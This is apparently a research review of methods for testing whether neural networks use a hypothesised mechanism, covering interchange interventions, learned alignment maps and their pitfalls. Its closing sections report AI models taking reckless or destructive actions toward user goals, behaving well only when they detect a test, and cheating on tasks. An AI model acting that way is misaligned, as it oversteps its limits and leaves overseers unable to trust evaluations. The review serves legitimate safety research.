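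The evaluator also has to know which components are irrelevant, and backup heads can make this hard to establish. A linear map may miss similarities between activations with a more complicated structure. The procedure uses interventions to create the variants but compares only activations, so it could fail to distinguish two models that store the same information in similar ways but use it differently.

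Congruity also requires us to choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva write that the level "depends wholly on the interventions" that produce the variants. If we vary only a few unimportant heads, the variants remain very similar, so even small differences between models count. Only larger differences count when we allow any change that preserves the algorithm, including different numbers of layers. They also prove that without a fixed level, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent, since we can describe both as a single step from input to output.

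### Choosing the level

I suggest using the coarsest level of description at which the candidate mechanisms predict different outputs on inputs the evaluator cares about.

A coarser level would treat mechanisms as the same when they behave differently where it matters, and a finer one would separate models over details that never affect an answer. For example, the earlier circuit studies found that larger Pythia models use more components for the name task but follow the same algorithm, so a test that required matching components would separate them from smaller ones for no practical reason.

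Modular addition with 59 numbers has only 3,481 possible inputs, and both released networks answer all of them correctly. Someone who only needs the sums has no reason to distinguish Clock from Pizza. The distinction matters if a developer plans to compress the network to one or two circles, because one network may then fail on nearly opposite pairs while the other does not. The description then has to include how the score depends on the distance between the two numbers.

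For permutations, the right level of description depends on the length of the series. Up to about 100 rearrangements, both algorithms give the correct order, and describing the model as combining steps in groups is enough. For longer series, the description must also include whether the model computes parity separately, because that predicts a particular kind of error.

Even the sorting algorithms in Sun and Toneva's calibration can give different answers. One sorts the list and checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal. Another sorts it and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. As described, the first would accept a list of ten fives, since every difference is zero, and the second would reject it. If such lists can occur, "sorts the list and then checks it" is too coarse a description of their mechanisms.

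The rule requires the evaluator to decide which inputs matter before comparing the models, and to reconsider the level if the range of inputs grows. It also leads to a quick check, which is to run both models on a sample of the inputs where two candidate mechanisms predict different outputs and see whether the difference appears.

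## When a positive result does not establish the mechanism

A model can get a perfect score on an interventional test without using the intended mechanism. The alignment map may have done the computation itself, several algorithms may predict the same results, or the intervention may have worked through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Tests that use learned maps can have all three problems, while swapping whole activations avoids most of them.

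### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if an alignment map, which converts activations into an algorithm's variables, may be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. We can number the possible inputs, as we can with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
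3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order of layers and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions requires the network to use the algorithm. The researchers consider the conditions reasonable for language models and prove that the second almost surely holds for Transformers with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding.

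The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we want to "show" that it computes a + b first. The map turns each activation into two numbers that both identify the input, and we declare that the first stands for a + b. If (1, 2, 3) is input 17 and (4, 5, 7) is input 42, their activations become (17, 17) and (42, 42).

Swapping the first number from input 42 into the run on input 17 gives (42, 17), a combination that no ordinary input produces. The pair still identifies both inputs, so we can work out that the algorithm would output 12, which is 4 + 5 from the source plus 3 from the base. We then define the map so that (42, 17) converts back to an activation from which the network outputs 12, which the third condition guarantees exists. We never run out of unused activations, because the possible activations form a larger infinity than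 the combinations we need.

If we want to show instead that the network computes b + c first, we convert (42, 17) back to an activation that gives 13. Neither result depends on how the network actually adds.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. The researchers therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and applied them to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, using the name task. Their hypothesised algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA (as in Mary, John, John, Mary). Swapping this variable's value between an ABAB sentence and an ABBA sentence should switch the answer to the other name.

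Models of every size reached an IIA of 100% with random weights, although an untrained model can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because untrained models don't meet its fifth condition. Presumably the activations contained enough information about the text for the map to compute the order of the names and produce an activation that led to the right name. After full training, the two smallest models, which never learned the task, scored lower than they had with random weights.

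Reporting accuracy alongside IIA would have exposed the problem here, but a trained model that solves the task by another mechanism would be harder to detect.

Simpler maps became good enough as training went on. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout, even before training. A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

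Linear maps may have learned part of the task too, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The map may have less to do once the model does the task itself, and the linear map may seem the most trustworthy because its score followed the model's accuracy most closely. The researchers share this intuition about linear maps but write that they can't justify it formally.

Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network that compared two pairs of vectors, linear maps found the result for each pair in the first two layers but much less well in the third. Flexible maps found it in all three, so they did not show where the network used it. They also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

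Still, a map that exists in theory can be impossible to learn in practice. For an algorithm that copies the first vector before comparing it, every type of map scored about 50%. A flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but scored no more than 55% on a training set of 1.28 million.

### A reply based on generalisation

Geiger and colleagues responded to the theorem in their 2025 work on computational explanation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the conditions implements every such algorithm, because the map gives perfect control over the network's answers. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs nobody has tested, and a lookup table doesn't help us predict that.

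Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. A child who has learned the general algorithm should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as they can tell up from down. A map based on how the system stores "same" should keep working for arrows, but an artificial map probably won't. Geiger and colleagues see this as a partial reason to prefer linear maps. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

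An experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this reply. The main tests on the name task used new sentences but reused names from the map's training data. When the researchers trained and tested the map on separate sets of names, even a flexible map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well.

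Testing on new inputs therefore detects maps that have memorised their training examples, but it doesn't detect every misleading map, since some false connections also hold for new inputs.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a flexible map, several incompatible accounts of a network can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

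In the first of two searches, the researchers ran each of the network's subnetworks alone and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that matched their activations. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Second, they started from a hypothesised algorithm and looked for groups of neurons where swaps had exactly the predicted effect. They tried only two of the 56 possible formulas and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each formula tried.

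I think the second search matters more here, even though its count was smaller. A subnetwork that can do the task alone isn't necessarily what the full network relies on, and an interpretation in the first search only had to match activations on ordinary inputs. The 159 mappings in the second search passed an interventional test. Some of them place the same algorithm in different neurons, which needn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses. But both algorithms passed, so a perfect IIA for one didn't rule out the other.

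"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so the test imposes few constraints, and we might hope that harder tasks leave fewer candidates. There is some evidence for this. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one function to four, though not significantly after that. Making the networks larger had the opposite effect:

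| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

None of the networks had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping in the second. Nobody can do such an exhaustive count on a language model, but the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why it would.

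Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that an explanation isn't unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. Mechanistic evaluation requires more, because its purpose is to distinguish the intended mechanism from an alternative. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem either, since one circuit may have just one neuron fewer than an entirely different one.

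An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by making a comparative claim. "The results fit algorithm A and rule out B and C" can be true even if an untested algorithm D also fits.

### Swaps that activate an unused route

Swapping part of an activation can change a model's answer in a way that has little to do with how the model ordinarily works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can activate a "dormant parallel pathway", which makes the model behave as if a feature had changed.

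We can see how with two coordinates. Suppose the first is −1 on the base input and 1 on the source input, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second would change the answer if it varied, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The model answers correctly because it gets the information from another site. The two activations here are

base = (−1, 0), source = (1, 0)

Now we swap only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

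new activation = base + [(source − base) · v] v

= (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The answer changes because the second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model stores the feature along the diagonal. Swapping either coordinate alone has no effect, and neither does swapping the whole activation, which gives (1, 0). Swapping along the diagonal changes the answer only because it uses a difference in the first coordinate to change the second.

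Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to the critique in 2024. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the published version of the critique. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of the reply's arguments, that a genuine feature may also lie partly along a direction that later layers ignore. For example, if the base is (−1, −1) and the source is (1, 1), the same diagonal swap gives (1, 1). Half of that change is in the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, but the model does use the second coordinate on ordinary inputs. An intervention that partly changes an ignored direction is therefore not necessarily misleading.

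Swapping the coordinates separately distinguishes the two cases, because swapping the second coordinate alone changes the answer only in the second example.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that an explanation found this way still lets us predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the aim is to steer the model, but a weaker one if we want to know how the model reached its answer before anyone intervened. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that a subspace is faithful to the model's own computation, though they don't reject subspace interventions.

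### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A dormant coordinate is unusual because ordinary inputs never vary it. Sutter and colleagues show that a misleading swap can also work through a direction the model uses all the time, and they call the result a parasite feature.

In their first example, they imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but feeds into nothing. They then test the absurd hypothesis that female subjects take plural verbs, so that "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". The model contains no such mechanism, but it has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

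A simple linear map can join the two. With invented numbers, let gender be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let number be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The map is

first variable = gender + number

second variable = gender

Both sentences are singular. "Man" changes from (−1, −1) to (−2, −1), and "woman" changes from (1, −1) to (0, 1). Putting the woman's first variable into the man's run gives (0, −1). When we convert back, gender is still −1, but number is 0 − (−1) = 1. The model now writes "The man next to the counter are", which seems to confirm the hypothesis.

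In this example, a 45-degree rotation would have moved the value for grammatical number only to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. Under stricter conditions, they prove a similar result for rotations, the usual maps in distributed alignment search.

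This also happens in real models. Sutter and colleagues used maps that apply a rotation and then an extra linear transformation to just two dimensions. In the one-billion-weight Pythia, with no added neuron, such maps let the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences.

A positive result for the absurd hypothesis is harmless because nobody would believe it. The result for the carried 1 in two-digit addition is more worrying, because these slightly more flexible maps appeared to detect it in Llama-3.1, where ordinary distributed alignment search had not.

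To check this result, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Activations for sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other diagonal. In the same test on real subject-verb agreement, activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

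They then removed both dimensions from the model's activations. Its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. So the model could add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. Later components may have compensated for its removal, and Llama-3.1 may store the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly. Still, the high score was not good evidence that the map had found the carry.

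### Which interventions are affected

Whole-activation swaps are much less exposed to these problems than learned maps:

| Problem | Swap of a whole activation | Swap through a learned map |
|---|---|---|
| The map does the computation | Doesn't arise, because there is no map to train | Serious for flexible maps |
| Several algorithms fit the results | Arises | Arises, and searching over maps adds candidates |
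| The swap joins unrelated directions within a site | Doesn't arise | Arises even for linear maps |

Swapping single neurons, or a direction that the evaluator chose in advance, involves no training that could overfit, but it can still combine parts of activations that never occur together. Swapping whole activations avoids that problem, though they can still be mismatched with the rest of the run.

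The recall and database-query evaluations both swapped whole activations, which avoids the problems of flexible maps and misleading subspaces but not the problem of non-uniqueness. In ordinary associative recall, for example, full recovery at the value's position is consistent with a model that stores the value's key there or one that stores the preceding token, because these are always the same token in that task. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires a task such as Associative Treecall, where related tokens can be farther apart.

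### Controls for learned maps

The most basic control is to train the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the untrained copy scores about as well, the result is not evidence of anything the model learned. A higher score from the trained model is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model uses the hypothesised algorithm. Reference scores from trained models that work differently are therefore still useful.

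Test inputs should be new in whatever respect the mechanism is supposed to ignore. The untrained Pythia model passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new. For arithmetic, the evaluator could hold out certain numbers entirely rather than certain pairs. Testing on new inputs won't reveal a parasite feature if the two directions that the feature joins also exist for those inputs.

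Testing rival algorithms is more demanding. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports an experiment in which a network saw three pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the middle pair and at least one other pair matched. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then combines the results with "or". The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair matches, then combines the results with "and". The researchers trained a separate network to use each algorithm.

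With linear maps, each network scored close to 100% for its own algorithm. For the rival algorithm, the first network scored about 75% and the second about 65%, where a swap with no effect would have scored 50%. With flexible maps, the difference between the two algorithms' scores almost disappeared in the first network and vanished in the second. So a high score is little evidence that a network uses an algorithm if the same maps also give the wrong algorithm a high score.

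The rival mechanism can be deliberately absurd, like the arbitrary answers in CausalGym. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps could use the presence of a carry to change a sum by amounts other than 10. No sensible method of addition would do that, so the success with 10 provides only weak evidence for the intended mechanism.

These results are a reason to limit the map's flexibility, but nobody knows exactly how much. A linear map can miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly, while a flexible map can succeed by computing the variable itself. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models' representations may be too complex for linear maps, and think researchers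 should use more expressive maps, with careful checks, when simple ones fail.

I would start with the simplest map that could plausibly work and report how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible. I would report the same scores for an untrained model and a rival algorithm. If only the most flexible maps succeed, the claim about the mechanism should rest on other evidence. If a low-dimensional linear map succeeds, the evaluator should swap its parts separately, remove them from the model, and check whether the direction that separates the inputs also controls the answer.

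### Identification assumptions

Every interventional result also depends on assumptions that the score itself doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about models should state these assumptions, as economists are expected to do. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold for the observed effect to support the causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

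- The components under test account for all the routes by which the information reaches the answer.
- Patching doesn't activate dormant parallel routes.
- The score reflects the causal property of interest.

Causal abstraction with learned maps also assumes that the map preserves the correspondence between model and algorithm under intervention, and that training finds a real correspondence rather than a statistical artefact. IIA can be high even if either assumption is false.

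Lin and Liu examined ten papers on model internals and found none with a section on the assumptions behind causal claims. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without discussing what else the claim required, and three more did so in part. One person coded these papers, and the sample wasn't random. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it used only abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so the papers may have stated their assumptions in the main text.

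Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, give reasons and evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For each core assumption, authors should also provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could actually fail.

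For the first version of the recall evaluation, such a list would have included the assumption that whenever a model joins a key and a value, the joined pair is visible between layers. It would also have included the finding that would refute this assumption, which is a pair joined inside one of Mamba's layers.

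## What a mechanistic result should count for

After a test, an evaluator has to decide what to conclude from the accuracy score and the mechanistic result together. In the table, "high" means accurate enough for the intended use, and "found" means the mechanistic result held up under the relevant controls.

| Accuracy | Intended mechanism | What the results support | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
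| High | Found | The model probably uses the mechanism on inputs like those tested | Inputs on which the mechanism and its likeliest rival give different answers |
| High | Not found | The model works another way, or the test missed the mechanism | The same test on a model known to have the mechanism, then a wider search of sites |
| Low | Found | The model has at least part of the mechanism, but something else limits it | Each later step in turn, then a larger model or longer training |
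| Low | Not found | Very little, since there may be no successful computation to explain | An easier version of the task, or a new training run |

The second row is the easiest to misread. Mamba seemed to belong there until Arora and colleagues could intervene inside its layers. If a wide search still finds nothing, it makes more sense to test the model's behaviour on inputs where the intended mechanism was supposed to help, such as much longer lists, than to reject the model.

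If the intended mechanism is direct retrieval, Hyena is close to the third row and BaseConv belongs in the fourth. If an evaluator tests only inputs that an inaccurate model got right, the mechanism found explains only the model's correct answers.

How much a result should change the evaluator's mind depends on how often models without the mechanism get the same result:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with the mechanism / pass rate without it)

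Suppose 90% of models with the intended mechanism pass a test and 20% of models without it do. If we start at even odds, a pass raises the probability of the mechanism to 82%, and a fail lowers it to 11%. If 60% of models without the mechanism pass, a pass raises the probability only to 60%. Few evaluations have enough reference models to estimate these rates, but even two or three would show whether the pass rate without the mechanism is closer to 20% or 60%.

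### Predicting performance on new inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict how it will do on new inputs. They tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B's answers would be right after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new currency symbol in a question about prices.

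Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism that researchers have already located on ordinary inputs. On the name task, for example, one variable records whether the first or the second name is the answer. Given a new sentence, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and store the part of the activation that holds the variable.
2. Insert it into runs on several ordinary sentences that the model answers correctly.
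3. Count how often the model now picks the name in the position that the stored variable should indicate.

If the transplanted variable works reliably in other sentences, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new sentence is right. This prediction doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The table shows five of the ten changes tested. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For the model's own confidence, the table gives the best score from four versions.

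| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at last token of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
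| Instruction following, increased length | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. The probe, for example, scored 0.96 on ordinary price questions, higher than counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.63 when the currency changed. It had presumably learned something that correlated with right answers in the original format but that the model didn't use to produce them.

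Huang and colleagues also found that sites with a higher IIA tended to predict correctness better on ordinary inputs, until IIA approached 1. Some early-layer sites had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes the variables at these sites easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A high IIA for one early step is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole computation will succeed.

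This is the best evidence so far that causal information has predictive value, but the study compares ways of predicting a single model's answers. It doesn't test whether, of two equally accurate models, the one with the higher mechanistic score will be more accurate on changed inputs, which is what an evaluator choosing between them wants to know. The evidence on that question is mixed. Among the models that tracked permutations, the algorithm a model used helped to predict its accuracy on longer series, but whether a recall model used induction didn't predict whether it would generalise to new pairs. A direct test would train many models to the same accuracy and score their mechanisms before measuring them on changed inputs.

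There is even less evidence at larger scale. *A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, offers 28 synthetic tasks that isolate abilities such as retrieval and aggregation. The set runs in under an hour on one GPU, and its rankings of architectures correlate with how well those architectures model ordinary text. The thesis also introduces a layer that combines attention with two kinds of state space component. Models built from this layer matched or beat Transformers and alternating hybrids at 150 million and one billion weights, with a growing advantage.

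That is useful for anyone designing an architecture, but "mechanistic" has a different meaning in the thesis. Its abstract describes tasks that each require a particular operation and mentions no interventions on activations. The thesis gives evidence that a well-chosen behavioural test on small models can predict results on larger ones.

### From synthetic recall to pretrained models

Large pretrained models also retrieve information in two steps, and they rely heavily on a few components to do it. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) call the steps gather and aggregate in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, which studied models with seven to eight billion weights, including the Transformer Llama-3.1 and two models based on Mamba.

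Suppose a prompt lists dictionary entries on separate lines, such as "scallops:84", and then asks for the value of "scallops". As *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) explains, a gather head collects the key and value at the newline that ends the entry. An aggregate head then finds the newline that matches the query and retrieves the value stored there.

Multiple-choice questions need the same operation, since the model has to match the right answer to its letter. Bick and colleagues kept the first 16 layers of Llama-3.1 and one head from each of the next two. This pruned model scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Without either of the two heads, it scored about 25%, which is chance. Its average on six other tests of knowledge and common sense, which don't require choosing a letter, stayed at 39%.

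The drop is so steep partly because pruning had removed anything that might have compensated. In the intact model, on a dictionary of 20 entries, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. Both heads matter there too, but the model keeps much of its accuracy when only one is removed.

A second experiment used a Mamba-2 model in which each layer had been trained separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1. The model scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. The prediction was that if the aggregate heads were the bottleneck, restoring Llama's own heads would raise the score and restoring other layers would not. Restoring the layer that contained them raised the score to 50%, and restoring a single head raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. This is stronger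 evidence than the ablation alone, because damaging a model can lower its score for many reasons, but few single changes would raise it this much.

Bick and colleagues note that their conclusion seems to contradict the finding that Transformers and state space models recall values differently. They attribute the discrepancy to the difference between shallow models trained on synthetic tasks and pretrained models tested on natural benchmarks. The revised account of Mamba brings the two conclusions closer. Most of the small Mamba models and the pretrained models also join the key-value pair in a similar place, the token right after the value, which is the next key in the small models and the newline in the pretrained ones.

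Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2026) studied a simpler form of copying in seven pretrained models. Their prompts repeated one token many times among random ones, and they measured the probability the models assigned to each token that had followed the repeated token earlier. In four Transformers, they removed the 1, 10, 50 or 100 heads that behaved most like induction heads. This reduced copying more than removing the same number of random heads in 13 of the 16 cases. The exceptions were Gemma with 1 or 10 heads removed and Qwen with 1 head removed.

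The other three models have a recurrent state, and there the researchers removed individual channels, chosen by a gradient estimate of their importance:

| Model | Drop in copying, top 5% of channels removed | Drop in copying, random 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (130 million weights) | 98% | 6% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 93% | 11% |
| RecurrentGemma | 68% | 43% |

With only 1% removed, the results were erratic. Removing the chosen channels improved copying in RecurrentGemma, and removing random ones nearly doubled it in Mamba. Bajaj and colleagues claim only that the same kind of copying depends on these channels, not that the channels are the equivalent of induction heads. A large ablation that stops copying shows where the model does something necessary, which is much less than the recall experiments established about small models.

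Models also process factual questions in partly shared and partly different ways. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked the flow of information from chosen words to the end of prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". In both GPT-2 and Mamba models, blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the later middle layers made the right answer less likely. But GPT-2 used the relation words ("is owned by") mostly in its early layers, while the Mamba models used them only in late ones. In one type of Mamba, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, and nobody has explained why.

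An evaluator can therefore reasonably take a hypothesis from a small synthetic model to a large one, but has to measure again where the effects occur and how large they are.

### Access, cost and gradient estimates

All of these experiments require the model's weights, or at least an interface that lets the evaluator read and replace activations. Companies that offer a model only as a service usually provide neither. Barez and colleagues point out that a result can also go out of date, because developers may update a model after release, which can change the mechanism without visibly changing benchmark scores.

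The next obstacle is computation. Activation patching needs a separate run for every site. With 32 layers and a 500-token prompt, there are 16,000 combinations of layer and position, so testing them all on 100 pairs takes 1.6 million runs. Counterfactual simulation needs less computation, but still multiplies the amount for each prediction by the number of ordinary inputs used. Bajaj and colleagues left Falcon-Mamba out of one set of ablations because it required too much computation.

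Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every swap from gradients, needs only two forward runs and one backward run per pair, or 300 runs for the example above. Its accuracy seems to depend on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared its estimates with real swaps in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

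When the researchers reversed directions in π0.5's instruction, for example from "left" to "right", the gradient estimates for several layers were close to zero, but real swaps there had a clear effect. Someone who used gradients to choose which sites to test with real swaps would have skipped those layers. It's safer to perform real swaps on a random sample of sites, including some with low estimates, and report how well the estimates match the measured effects for that model.

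Mechanistic evaluation is limited on tasks without a clear algorithm, and more computing power won't change that. Counterfactual simulation did no better than the model's confidence on ordinary MMLU questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so any causal model of the whole test is very incomplete. The evaluator can still test the part of a task that does have an algorithm. For example, Bick and colleagues studied how a model finds the letter of an answer but left open how it knows the answer.

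### What developers' system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the tests it ran on the new model, has a section on "white-box analyses", which use the model's internals. These analyses include large-scale monitoring of activations from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on these methods, Anthropic split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to identify the causally important ones. Given the results for π0.5, a feature selected this way is a good candidate for an intervention, but the gradient doesn't replace the intervention.

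According to the card for the later Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic adds that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. Taken alone, this describes what the activations contain and leaves open whether the awareness affects what the model does.

Anthropic has tried intervening on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company looks for unspoken awareness in the activations, suppresses it, and checks whether behaviour changes. This is the right way to test whether the awareness affects behaviour, provided that suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount changes behaviour less.

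Anthropic reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means that a judge connected signs of awareness in the model's internals to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

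The missing estimate matters for interpreting every other safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts but never in the 43% where it is aware of the test. Its rate in the others is then 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If awareness makes no difference, the rate outside tests could be 1%. This comparison is crude because the scenarios that look like tests may differ in other ways. It would be better to suppress the awareness and rerun the same scenarios.

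### Which claims need which evidence

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an account of a model's internals can itself be an evaluation if it meets three standards. The account must be falsifiable, so that a failed intervention can show that a proposed repair targets the wrong cause. It must also be reproducible, which means the same mechanism should appear in new runs and on different data. Finally, it must predict failures before they happen.

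They illustrate the second standard with a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A neuron controls the choice of the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which wouldn't be. Only inputs that separate the two, such as sentences about male teachers or female doctors, can show which one it responds to.

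Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many current methods fall short. Interventions on a supposed feature often affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case they cite, a feature associated with refusing requests in chat didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Their argument is about what interpretation could be, and Huang and colleagues' evidence on prediction supports it for a handful of well-understood tasks.

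Other researchers emphasise better behavioural tests. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Anyone who watches the negotiation can see the difference. They also give a real example from robotics, where a controller that only switches its motors fully on or off can match ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks. This switching could damage a physical robot, and it can be detected by looking at the controller's actions.

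They see this work as a complement to interpretability. It is often more practical for AI agents that act over many steps, because much of what we want to know is how the agent acts when its surroundings change. The database-query evaluation also supports their case, since removing the schema from the prompt separated the two models more clearly than patching did.

The case against relying on behaviour alone is strongest for claims that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to put limits on bias. But they argue that the tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

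Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version. Suppose one model always follows the rules, and another follows them only when it detects a test. If the second detects every test in a finite set, both produce the same distribution of results, so no analysis of those results can distinguish them. The proof assumes that the model can detect the tests and is flexible enough to act on what it detects. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to comply when explicitly told that it was being evaluated. Its behaviour changed when the same intent was only implied. He stresses that behavioural tests remain informative about the conditions they cover.

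A behavioural test can sometimes expose this dependence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on a task where Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison works because Fable 5.2 hadn't already treated the original task as a test to behave well on. It can't detect a model that suspects every test without being told.

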